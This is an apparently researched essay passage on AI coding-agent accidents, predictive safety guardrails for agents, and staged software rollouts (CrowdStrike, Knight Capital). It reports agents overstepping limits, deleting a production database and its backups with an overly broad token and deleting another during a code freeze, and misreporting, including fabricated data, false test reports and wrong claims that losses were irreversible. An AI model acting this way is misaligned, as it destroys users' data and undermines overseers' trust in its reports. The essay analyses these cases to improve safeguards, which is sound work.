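WinBuzzer, following Gupta's analysis, identifies the main fault as the lack of a "read-after-write" check. In such a check, a program predicts the state of the system after a command, runs the command, then reads the real system and continues only if it matches the prediction. A check after `mkdir` would have shown that the new folder was not on the desktop, whether the command had failed or had created the folder elsewhere. The agent could then have stopped before moving any files.

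The agent did read something back, but its choice couldn't distinguish success from failure. An observation changes the odds that a command worked by the factor

P(observation | success) / P(observation | failure).

The old folder has no files left in it whether the files reached the new folder, were overwritten or went to the wrong place. The probability of seeing an empty listing is close to 1 in each case, so the factor is about 1 and the listing gives the agent almost no evidence about whether the move worked. Finding all 40 files in the new folder would have been strong evidence that it worked, because a failed move would hardly ever produce that result.

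The read that checks a write must also not repeat the write's mistake. If the two dots led to the wrong place, a check for `..\anuraag_xyz project` would look in that same place and find the folder there. To catch the error, the agent would have to use the desktop's full path, starting from the drive letter. The two smart-home simulators that never disagreed had the same weakness.

According to one programmer who studied the transcript, Gemini CLI repeatedly stated that it could see only the files inside the project folder, and the destination was outside it. If so, the agent could send files to a place it couldn't inspect. A tool that limits where an agent can read should apply the same limits to writing, so that the agent can check every change it can make.

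Every command also returns a number, with zero meaning success. Checking this number is quick and catches many failures, provided the tool passes it on to the model. One commenter had seen coding agents that couldn't determine whether a command had failed. But zero shows only that the command ran without an error, so a command that created a folder in the wrong place would still return zero.

Sometimes the command itself can include the check. If the destination ends in a backslash, as in `..\anuraag_xyz project\`, Windows treats it as a folder and moves nothing if the folder doesn't exist. One commenter tried this with a missing folder, and Windows reported moving no files. The backslash would have prevented the overwriting in Gupta's first analysis, but it wouldn't prevent a move into an existing folder in the wrong place.

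A more general remedy is to replace the move with three steps. The agent copies the files to the new folder, compares the copies with the originals, and deletes the originals only if they match. This temporarily takes more disk space, but deletion is hard to undo, and the agent now does it only after checking the copies.

### When reading back comes too late

Suppose an agent makes *n* separate writes on the same wrong assumption, and each write does damage *d*. Without checks, the total damage is *nd*. If the agent reads back after every write and the first reading exposes the mistake, the damage is *d*. An agent moving 40 files one at a time would then lose one file instead of 40.

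If a single command affects everything, *n* is 1 and reading back saves nothing. The agent's `move *` was such a command. If it had really overwritten the files, a check straight afterwards would only have confirmed the loss. A check after `mkdir` would have been in time because making an empty folder does no harm. Similarly, the water utility can notice a silent valve in time to protect the other 999 only if they haven't received the new firmware yet.

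A safeguard for an irreversible write therefore has to act before the write. Gemini CLI's documentation page *Checkpointing* describes a feature that does this. When the user approves an edit, the tool saves a copy of the whole project in a hidden store in the user's home folder, along with the conversation so far, before the agent changes the file. The page gives the tool's own editing functions as examples of what triggers a snapshot, whereas Gupta's agent moved his files with ordinary system commands. The snapshot also covers only the project, so it wouldn't help if an agent damaged something elsewhere on the disk.

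A snapshot is useful only if the accident doesn't destroy it too. Programmers in the discussion advised saving every version of a project in Git, which keeps a history of changes, but others replied that an agent can delete the history along with the files. One of them recommended running the agent under a separate user account that can edit only certain files. This protects the backups as long as they aren't among those files.

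### PocketOS and the limits of a staging environment

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, citing the company's founder, Jer Crane, reports that this took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

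The agent was supposed to work only in a staging environment, a copy of the service where developers test changes. According to the technology site Techzine, it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by itself. It used an access token, a password for programs, that was meant for a limited purpose but in practice gave broad powers over the company's Railway account. It then deleted a storage volume that also held the backups, apparently assuming that the deletion would affect only staging. Railway didn't ask for confirmation or keep staging separate from the live system for this action.

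Reading back the state after the deletion would not have helped, because it would have correctly shown that the volume no longer existed. The agent needed to check the volume before deleting it, for example by looking up which services used it and when a program had last written to it. The volume was still receiving reservations from real customers, so it was clearly not a spare copy.

That precaution works only if the agent takes it. A token valid only in staging gives better protection, because Railway would have refused the deletion whatever the agent assumed. A command can reach whatever its permissions allow, even if the developers meant it only for staging. Crane drew a similar lesson, blaming the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for those connections. Techzine added that safety rules written into an agent's instructions aren't enforceable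 controls.

Narrow permissions take more work, since somebody has to issue a separate token for each task and replace it when the task changes. But that work is small compared with losing a company's main database. A provider can also protect customers whose tokens are too broad by hiding a deleted volume for a few days before erasing its data.

Press accounts disagree about how much data PocketOS eventually recovered. Techzine reported that the most recent restore point was months old and that the company couldn't fully recover the data from the months since. Live Science reported that rental companies couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. Even a complete recovery would have come too late for these companies, so for them the deletion was irreversible, as the loss of water was for the dialysis clinic.

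### Why a confession is poor evidence

After each of these incidents, the agent wrote an explanation that read like a confession, and journalists put the most dramatic lines in their headlines. Gemini CLI's agent described its "gross incompetence", said that `mkdir` had probably failed silently and called the result "irreversible". The agent at PocketOS wrote that it had made assumptions without verifying them.

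The files still existed, so Gemini's confession was wrong about the most important fact, and there is little reason to trust its account of the cause. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. It can reread the commands and their output, but the conversation doesn't record the computation that led it to choose those commands.

One programmer in the discussion of Gupta's post suggested demonstrating this by giving a model an invented transcript in which it appears to have done something strange, then asking it why. The programmer predicted that the model would offer plausible reasons for actions it had never taken.

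Another participant defended asking the model for an explanation. The text an agent works from can be very long, and some tools don't show all of it to the user, so the model may point out an error message or a missing piece of output sooner than a person would. This is a reasonable use of an explanation if somebody checks it. Gupta relied on Gemini's explanation and on later analysis by Gemini and Claude, and he wrote afterwards that they had badly misled him. A more thorough search of his disk corrected them.

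The most useful facts about the PocketOS incident are that the token had permissions it shouldn't have had, one call was enough to delete a production volume, and the backups were on that volume. Engineers can confirm and fix these problems without relying on the agent's account of why it made the call.

### The rollback that worked

Replit sells an agent that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 it deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor and the founder of SaaStr. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything because of a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would be impossible and that the data were gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

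He had reason to doubt the agent by then because, according to WinBuzzer, it had also made up data and given false reports about its tests. Replit's chief executive said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, and the company promised better safeguards.

To call an action reversible or irreversible is to predict whether it can be undone, and that prediction can be wrong either way. The Replit and Gemini agents both declared a permanent loss where there wasn't one. PocketOS had backups, which would normally suggest that a deletion was reversible, but the deletion removed them too.

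Wrongly believing that an action is reversible leads people to take it without enough care, while wrongly believing that it is irreversible does the most harm afterwards, when people stop looking for data they could still recover.

A recovery is worth attempting on average if *qV* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that it will work, *V* is the value of what it would save and *c* is the effort of trying. Suppose a team would need 200 hours to rebuild a lost database, and a rollback takes three hours to try. Even if the team thinks the rollback has only a 5% chance of working, trying it saves an average of ten hours of rebuilding, more than the three hours it takes. Giving up would make sense only if an agent's statement that the data are gone lowered that probability below 1.5%.

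Attempting a recovery can make things worse. Deleted files often remain on a disk until new data overwrites them, so a careless recovery can destroy the files it is meant to save. A rollback can also erase newer work, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments. The first step is therefore to stop all writing to the affected system and copy its current contents somewhere else, if that is still possible.

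The best evidence that an action is reversible comes from a test restoration done beforehand. A team can delete a test database, restore it from the backup on a separate machine, and check whether the records are complete and how long the work took. If PocketOS had tried to restore from a copy stored outside the live volume, it would have found no copy or one that was months old. Drills are good at finding backups that don't work at all, but a few successes don't prove much about rare failures. After 20 successes in a row, a failure rate as high as 14% is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence.

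Before acting, a team should therefore assume that an action is irreversible until somebody has shown that they can undo it. If an accident does cause a loss, the team should try to recover what was lost before concluding that the loss is permanent.

### Who should repair the damage

Vanlightly doubts that an agent should try to repair its own damage. He calls the problem drift, meaning that the agent's internal picture of the system has diverged from the real one. The same false picture that caused the damage will also guide the repair. When Gupta asked for the files back, Gemini CLI's agent looked for them in a desktop folder that didn't exist, and the attempt failed harmlessly. If another folder had existed under that name, the agent might have moved somebody else's files while trying to undo its mistake.

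He proposes preparing for recovery outside the agent, with methods that databases have used for decades. The system can log each operation before carrying it out, so people can later see what happened and reverse it. It can keep old versions of data instead of overwriting them, and record corrections as new entries. It can hold backups that ordinary programs can read but not change.

With a log of full addresses, Gupta could have seen where his files had gone. Lemkin was able to recover his database from saved versions, even though the agent had ruled out recovery. PocketOS needed a recent backup that the agent's token couldn't delete. People can set up these methods without predicting which mistake an agent will make, but they have to do so before the agent starts work.

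## Language models that predict the consequences of an action

Backups and logs help people recover after an agent makes a mistake. A predictive safeguard works before the mistake, by extending the simple gate that lets an agent act only if a world model predicts success.

When the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a storage volume, the world model (usually another language model) checks the likely consequences against a set of safety rules. The gate lets the agent go ahead if the predicted risk is within a set limit. Otherwise, it returns the action for revision, often with an explanation, and the agent's next proposal goes through the same check.

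Safeguards of this kind include *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), for agents that operate phones, and *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues), which uses forecasts to limit which tools an agent can acquire.

### The case for looking ahead

Some harmful actions look harmless when the agent takes them. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the whole computer's version of Python while setting up a programming project. The project then runs, but other programs that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A reactive safeguard, which evaluates an action only by the current state, would probably allow the change.

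SafePred's world model reads the contents of the screen, the user's task, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It then predicts, in ordinary language, how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether the action would be hard to undo. It doesn't simulate later screens one by one, because each prediction would build on the errors of the last. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also identifies compounding errors as a limit on long simulations by language models.

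The world model next lists the safety rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds the limit, the agent receives advice on the action and revises its plan. In one case, an agent was about to type the placeholder "password" into a prompt for administrator rights. The world model predicted that the password could be exposed in logs or scripts. After receiving the advice, the agent waited for a person to type the password.

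Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On WASP, a set of web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the safety rules from 54.8% to 97.6%, and the share it completed from 63.1% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, compliance rose from 87% to 99% and completion from 22% to 35%. With HarmonyGuard, a reactive safeguard, the agent reached 92.9% compliance on WASP and 93% on OS-Harm, and completed fewer tasks on both than with SafePred. These results are evidence that a predictive safeguard can make an agent safer without making it less useful.

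The evidence on delayed harm is thinner, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks barely represent it. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved delayed harm. The agent complied in 41 of them without a safeguard, 41 with HarmonyGuard and all 44 with SafePred. The paper lists a 35% completion rate for these tasks, but that repeats the overall figure. Its other counts imply 11 completed tasks out of 44, against ten without a safeguard. SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and tasks took about three times as long.

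*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the delay by replacing the written forecast with a small neural network. The network keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of everything the agent has done and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From this it calculates one score for immediate harm and another for accumulated risk. Risk can accumulate through steps that are each routine. For example, an agent might leak an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link.

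DreamGuard returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK in about 0.025 seconds. BLOCK means the immediate risk is high, while HOLD usually means weaker signs of risk have accumulated. DreamGuard's HOLD doesn't identify a missing fact that someone could check, unlike the HOLD verdict in industrial control software. DreamGuard also doesn't suggest a safer action.

The team takes the highest score from each of a set of safe runs and sets the HOLD limit so that few of these scores reach it. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the limit would be the 95th-lowest of these scores. About 5% of new safe runs should then trigger an alarm, if they resemble the original 99.

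DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs it had not seen on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the training data, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages fit 26 of 27 unsafe runs and one of 27 safe runs, so the sample was small. With the same limits on three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 9.8% to 29.4% of safe ones, so an operator would need to reset the limits for each new kind of work.

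Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it flagged only 37% of unsafe runs and 44% of safe ones. This doesn't contradict SafePred's own results, which measured how an agent behaved after it had a chance to revise its actions, not how well SafePred flagged recorded runs. But it does show that a high score on one test may reveal little about performance on another.

### Three levels of involvement

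Comparing an agent that has a safeguard with one that doesn't can't reveal which part of the safeguard made the difference. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, by a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology, examines the parts separately. The team ran four agents at three levels of involvement:

- With no prediction, the agent acted on its own reasoning.
- With optional prediction, the agent could ask a world model for a forecast and was free to ignore it.
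- With an enforced gate, the world model checked each eligible action, and the agent had to revise any that the gate rejected.

In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model. All three levels kept the test environment's ordinary permissions and restrictions.

One environment, HarnessAudit, contains digital workflows such as filing a compliance report, with limits on which tools, records and information the agent may use. Its safety adherence score subtracts penalties for breaking these limits. Two other scores measure how appropriately the agent used its tools and how much of the task it completed. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

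The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks such as cleaning a fan. The team measured how often the agent reached the goal and how many of its attempted actions failed. It also measured confirmed safe success, the share of runs in which the checks confirmed that the agent reached the goal safely. A variant of this measure leaves out runs where the checks were inconclusive.

Each cell in the table gives the result with no prediction, with optional prediction and with the enforced gate, in that order.

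| Agent | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Confirmed safe success, household (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

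On digital workflows, the enforced gate raised safety adherence for all four agents, including a rise from 76.81 to 85.10 for Qwen. Some of the difference may be chance, because two more measurements of Qwen without prediction, made for other comparisons, gave 77.4 and 78.8. The score can therefore vary by two points with no change in the safeguard. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than this variation, but the other three agents' gains are much larger. Completion fell for three agents, and GLM's fell most, by more than eight points.

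The household results are much less clear. Confirmed safe success rose for Gemini and fell for the other three models, but Qwen's percentages are consistent with 161 runs, in which case its fall amounts to one run. Gemini's percentages are consistent with 157 runs without the gate and only 94 with it, so its large gain may partly reflect a different set of tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 5.5 points lower on the household tasks when optional forecasts were available, even though it never requested one, so its 1.5-point fall with the gate is weak evidence of harm. GLM's seven-point fall is stronger evidence.

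Letting agents choose whether to request a forecast had no consistent benefit. On digital workflows, they requested one in 25% to 47% of runs. After a forecast, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0% and 20%.

The enforced gate also used about 6.3 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent on digital workflows and 3.2 times as many on household tasks, because each revision needs another forecast and the models process the history and the rules again each time. That much computation might be acceptable before an irreversible action, but it is a lot for every step.

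### Why an accurate predictor can miss most risks

When most actions are safe, a predictor can be right most of the time and still miss most of the risky ones. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 proposed actions are risky. Predictor A rarely flags an action as risky, while predictor B flags more of them.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions caught, out of 50 | 20 | 45 |
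| False alarms, out of 950 safe actions | 10 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Recall (share of risky actions caught) | 40% | 90% |
| Risk among actions that pass | 3.1% | 0.6% |

A is more accurate than B, but an action that passes A is about five times as likely to be risky as one that passes B. Even a predictor that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate, so the permission rule should depend on the last row rather than on accuracy.

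B's false alarms also matter, because an agent takes many steps. In a test on recorded steps from WASP, SafePred flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, about 60% of tasks with 20 steps, all safe, would have at least one false alarm. DreamGuard accounts for this by setting its limit from the highest score in a whole run.

The Harbin team tested seven predictors on recorded runs. Like predictor A, they often had fairly high accuracy but low recall. They also often failed to identify which rule an action would break. Giving them the full safety rules for the task could improve recall, but sometimes lowered accuracy.

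The predictors also had to judge later actions, up to five steps ahead in the digital workflows and two in the household tasks. Recall often dropped sharply for actions beyond the current one, even where accuracy hardly changed. The decline wasn't steady for every model. Recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, when it judged the later step directly. Predicting each intermediate step before judging the later one gave no consistent advantage.

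Prediction is difficult partly because the predictor has no record of what the agent will do next. The team compared each forecast with the continuation the agent actually took, so a predictor could produce a sound forecast for a different continuation and still score badly. An operator faces the same uncertainty, though, and delayed harm is the main reason to use a predictive safeguard.

### What happened when the forecasts were wrong on purpose

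The Harbin team then kept the enforced gate and altered the forecasts. If the gate makes agents safer because its forecasts are good, making the forecasts worse should remove the benefit.

In one version, the team kept the verdict of risky or safe but replaced the explanation of the risk with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The team treats this as evidence that the safety gain didn't depend on the forecast's content. But the verdict is part of that content, and the gate can block an action using the verdict alone. A narrower reading is that Qwen needed the explanation to find another way of finishing the task, but not to stay within the rules. Gemini did worse on both measures with irrelevant text, so the explanation seems to have helped it with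 both.

In the most drastic version, the team inverted everything, including the verdict, so the gate rejected actions forecast as safe and admitted those forecast as risky. Qwen's safety adherence was 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, but its task completion was only 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

This probably happened because most proposed actions were harmless, so the inverted gate rejected nearly everything. The adherence score subtracts points only for broken rules, so an agent that does almost nothing scores well. Similarly, an agent that never bought the plane ticket would get full marks on the web-page test.

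A safety score of this kind is therefore not enough evidence on its own to authorise an action. An operator needs to know how many of the actions that pass the gate turn out to be harmful, and a gate that passes almost nothing provides few cases to count. A measure that combines safety with task completion is better, because an idle agent scores zero on it. Examples are confirmed safe success and SafePred's share of tasks the agent completed within the rules, which rose from 22% to 34% on OS-Harm.

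Even a combined score has limited use outside the laboratory. SafePred, DreamGuard and the Harbin gates were all tested in environments where researchers chose the tasks and the hazards. The scores can show that one safeguard works better than another on those tasks, but not how often a real action that passes will do harm. To learn that, an operator would have to compare the safeguard's passes with real outcomes, as Zhan and colleagues did with light switches.

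### Checking each action in a sandbox

The team also tried replacing the forecast with a real result. The safeguard first ran each action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment in its current state, and checked the outcome against the safety rules.

Gemini's safety adherence rose to 82.4, ten points higher than with forecasts, and it completed slightly more of its tasks. Qwen and GLM did no better than with forecasts, scoring 84.7 and 73.8. All three still committed some violations. A sandbox can verify what one action does from one state, but an agent can pass every check and still break a rule over several steps. In the leaked-file example, moving the file to a shared folder would pass, even though the move makes the later link dangerous.

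An agent may also stop checking because a forecast is favourable. In one run, an agent consulted the world model because filing a compliance report was irreversible. The forecast put the risk at zero, and the agent filed the report without further checks. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

In another run, the agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model's output recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to do this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model identified the strip as still live but estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The gate admitted the action even though the hazard hadn't changed, and the run failed both its safety check and its goal. A gate could guard against this by requiring evidence that the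 state has changed before admitting an action it has already rejected.

### Giving agents an exact simulator

Better forecasts help only if agents use them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting agents try actions in an exact copy of the environment before taking them. The simulated tasks included crossing a frozen lake, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban.

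Of the nine models tested, six had a lower average success rate with the copy than without it, two improved by one or two percentage points, and one stayed the same. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89% with the copy, but its average over all the tasks rose only from 47% to 48%.

Some models used the copy much more often than others. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its average success fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required every agent to simulate before acting, average performance fell further on every kind of task. Agents that simulated more often were also less likely to succeed, though this may be partly because they simulated more on hard tasks.

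Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. In a separate set of questions about images, agents often used simulations from a video model to confirm a single guess, which could make a wrong guess look more plausible. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating and comparing several possibilities, so that the result can count against the agent's first guess.

The test may understate the value of simulation. In the published procedure, each simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real action does, so some agents may have failed because they ran out of turns. The nine models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use simulators better. However, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the Harbin household tasks, which suggests that offering a forecast still isn't enough.

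### Predicting what other people will do

A puzzle can be copied exactly if nothing in it moves unless the agent moves it. Most real systems contain other people and programs, whose next actions the agent can't see. In the Amazon outage, for example, what happened to an old plan depended on what another program was doing at the same time.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect together. To predict the next board from its own orders, a player has to combine two things:

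P(board | own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | own orders) × P(board | all orders).

The sum runs over every set of orders the other players might give, and each probability also depends on the game so far. The last factor comes from the rules of the game, and the factor before it requires predicting the other players' orders.

Language models learned the rules of a game much better than they learned to predict its players. After training on recorded games, Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's. In the phases where armies move and fight, its accuracy was 30.8% with every player's orders and 1.8% with one player's. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

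Predicting consequences with a language model can make plans look better than they are. Ni and colleagues had an agent play Diplomacy against six computer opponents, both in the game's real rules engine and inside language models that predicted each new board. The agent succeeded if, after ten phases, it held at least as many supply centres, the territories that decide the game, as it had at the start. When the language model wasn't given the opponents' orders, the agent succeeded more often inside most of the models tested than in the engine. When the team replayed orders from the predicted games in the engine, those orders succeeded far less often than orders the agent chose while playing in the engine.

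Giving the agent more plans to choose from raised the predicted gain from the best-looking plan but hardly changed the real gain. Some of this would happen even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose ten plans are equally good and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error. The plan with the highest forecast will look better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, because it is the plan whose error is most favourable. A utility that simulated ten update schedules and picked the one with the lowest predicted risk would underestimate that schedule's risk for the same reason.

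The opponents in these games followed a fixed program that imitates human players, so the results may not apply to people who adapt. Ni and colleagues recommend planning for a range of moves that others might make instead of relying on a single prediction. For the water utility, this would mean simulating the valve update once with the standby main open and once with it closed, even if the crew has no plans to close it.

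## One update, many devices: CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

A forecast that allowed for both positions of the standby main could still be wrong about valve 613, which has a different motor from the others. Engineers who look after many devices usually test an update on a few of them, or on a model of one, and assume that the rest will respond the same way. In 2012 one of Knight Capital's eight servers responded differently from the rest, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In 2024 CrowdStrike checked an update against a description that didn't match its customers' computers, and millions of those computers crashed.

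### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The part that runs on each computer is called the sensor. On Windows, the sensor includes a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the machine.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, which contain code, in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company installs a new version on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, then offers it to everyone, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out settings files that list new patterns for the existing code to look for. In July 2024 it did not release these files in stages, because they were meant to keep up with attackers.

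Version 7.11 of the sensor, released that February, could detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definitions file gave each detection rule of this kind 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in position 21. The update of 19 July was the first to put a specific pattern there. By then, the new type of rule had passed a series of checks:

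| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development, with 12 test cases | Every rule had a wildcard in position 21 |
| Stress test on several versions of Windows, 5 March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four rules released to customers, March and April | None of them used the 21st input |
| Validation of the new rules, July | The validator also expected 21 inputs |

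CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows notified a sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory, treated it as an address and tried to read from that address. The address wasn't valid, so Windows crashed.

The four successful releases to real customers provided no evidence about position 21, because each used a wildcard there. More releases with a wildcard in that position would not have helped. The validator was not an independent check either, because it compared the rules with the same definitions file that contained the mistake. Loading the new rule into one real sensor would probably have exposed the fault in minutes. CrowdStrike had done this kind of test for the first rule of each type but not for later ones, and it now tests every rule this way.

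Every Windows sensor from version 7.11 onwards had the same fault, so the CrowdStrike failure was not strictly device divergence. The devices all differed in the same way from the description that CrowdStrike had checked the update against.

### Why withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that connected later were safe. But the sensor saves these files to disk, and its driver loads early when Windows starts. An affected computer could therefore load the bad file and crash again before downloading the correction.

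GeekWire reported that the repair was to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, somebody had to do this on each computer unless the organisation's technicians could automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, compared with the week before the update.

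Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines and other organisations that run critical services.

The release was harder to reverse than it looked. CrowdStrike could withdraw the file from its own servers in a moment, but the computers that most needed the correction could no longer receive it.

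### One server in eight

Knight Capital Americas was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described Knight's failure in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Eight of Knight's servers ran a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was preparing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to begin on 1 August. The new code was to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, to activate the new code.

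Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After the move, the function would no longer stop when an order was filled, but this did no harm while nobody used it.

From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the same kind of order had two different results:

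| | Seven updated servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| Code activated by the flag | New programme | Power Peg |
| After filling the customer's order | Stopped | Kept trading |

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would also pay $12 million to settle the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

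While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. The new code wasn't at fault, and removing it made those servers run Power Peg too, because incoming orders still carried the flag. The old version had been safe only while no orders used the flag.

Knight had also received a warning. Between 8:01 am and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

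### How a canary release works

In a canary release, engineers put an update on a few devices and extend it to more only if those devices keep working properly. The name comes from the canaries that miners used to carry underground because the birds collapsed from poisonous gas before people did.

Before the release, the engineers decide what counts as failure. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, requires every team to define its measures of success and failure, its rollout plan and its response if a step fails (*Code Orange*, 2025). Silence should count as a possible failure, because a crashed computer can't report its crash. In the CrowdStrike case, the clearest signal would have been sensors dropping offline.

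The update then goes to the first group. Cloudflare starts with its employees' traffic and moves on to growing shares of its customers, beginning with those on the free service.

The engineers compare the updated devices with similar unchanged ones. Suppose the water utility updates ten valves, and three stop responding overnight. If three of ten unchanged valves also stop, the likely cause is something both groups share, such as a radio mast. If all ten unchanged valves still respond, the update is a more likely cause. Comparing the updated valves with their own record from the night before would not show whether the update or a sudden frost stopped them.

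With so few valves, the failures could be due to chance. If three of the 20 were going to fail with or without the update, there is about an 11% chance that all three would be among the ten updated ones. This doesn't prove that the firmware is faulty, but it is more than enough reason for the utility to stop the update, because stopping by mistake does so little harm.

A waiting period comes next, and its length matters less than whether the devices encounter the conditions that would trigger a fault. An ordinary event in Windows was enough to trigger CrowdStrike's fault. Knight installed its code over several days, but the trading programme that would use it had not begun, so those days gave no evidence about how the servers would handle the new orders.

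Finally, the software either extends the update to a larger group or halts. Cloudflare's system automatically restores the previous version if a step fails, which is faster than waiting for someone to diagnose the fault. Knight's experience is a reason to test the rollback too, under the conditions in which it would be used.

### What a canary would have caught

A canary release would almost certainly have caught CrowdStrike's fault, because any group of Windows computers with a recent sensor would have started crashing soon after the file arrived. Those computers would still have needed repair by hand, which is a good reason to start with the company's own machines. A group of Macs would not have revealed the fault, since it affected only Windows.

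Knight's fault is a harder case because a trial on one server chosen at random would have had a seven in eight chance of using a server that worked. Turning on the remaining servers one by one would eventually have reached the faulty one, but this might not have limited the damage much, because a single server was enough to start the disaster. Knight also needed to limit how many orders the servers could send and how much money they could commit.

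The SEC identified two simpler controls. A second technician checking the installation could have noticed the missing code. A program comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have detected the runaway trading, which averaged about 1,500 trades a second. The installation check is also better than a canary for finding a missed server, because it can cover all eight servers before any of them trades.

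The same problem is worse in a large fleet. If ten of the utility's 1,000 valves have a replacement motor that the new firmware damages, a random group of ten has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Volunteers may be even less representative, because people who ask for new software early often have newer equipment. Engineers can include at least one device of every known version, but they can't select for differences that the inventory doesn't record. So they need to keep comparing and waiting at every later stage, even if the first devices did well.

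### When an update can't wait

Security companies have a serious objection to staged releases. While engineers watch the first devices to receive an update, every other device lacks the new protection, and attackers may already be using the flaw it guards against.

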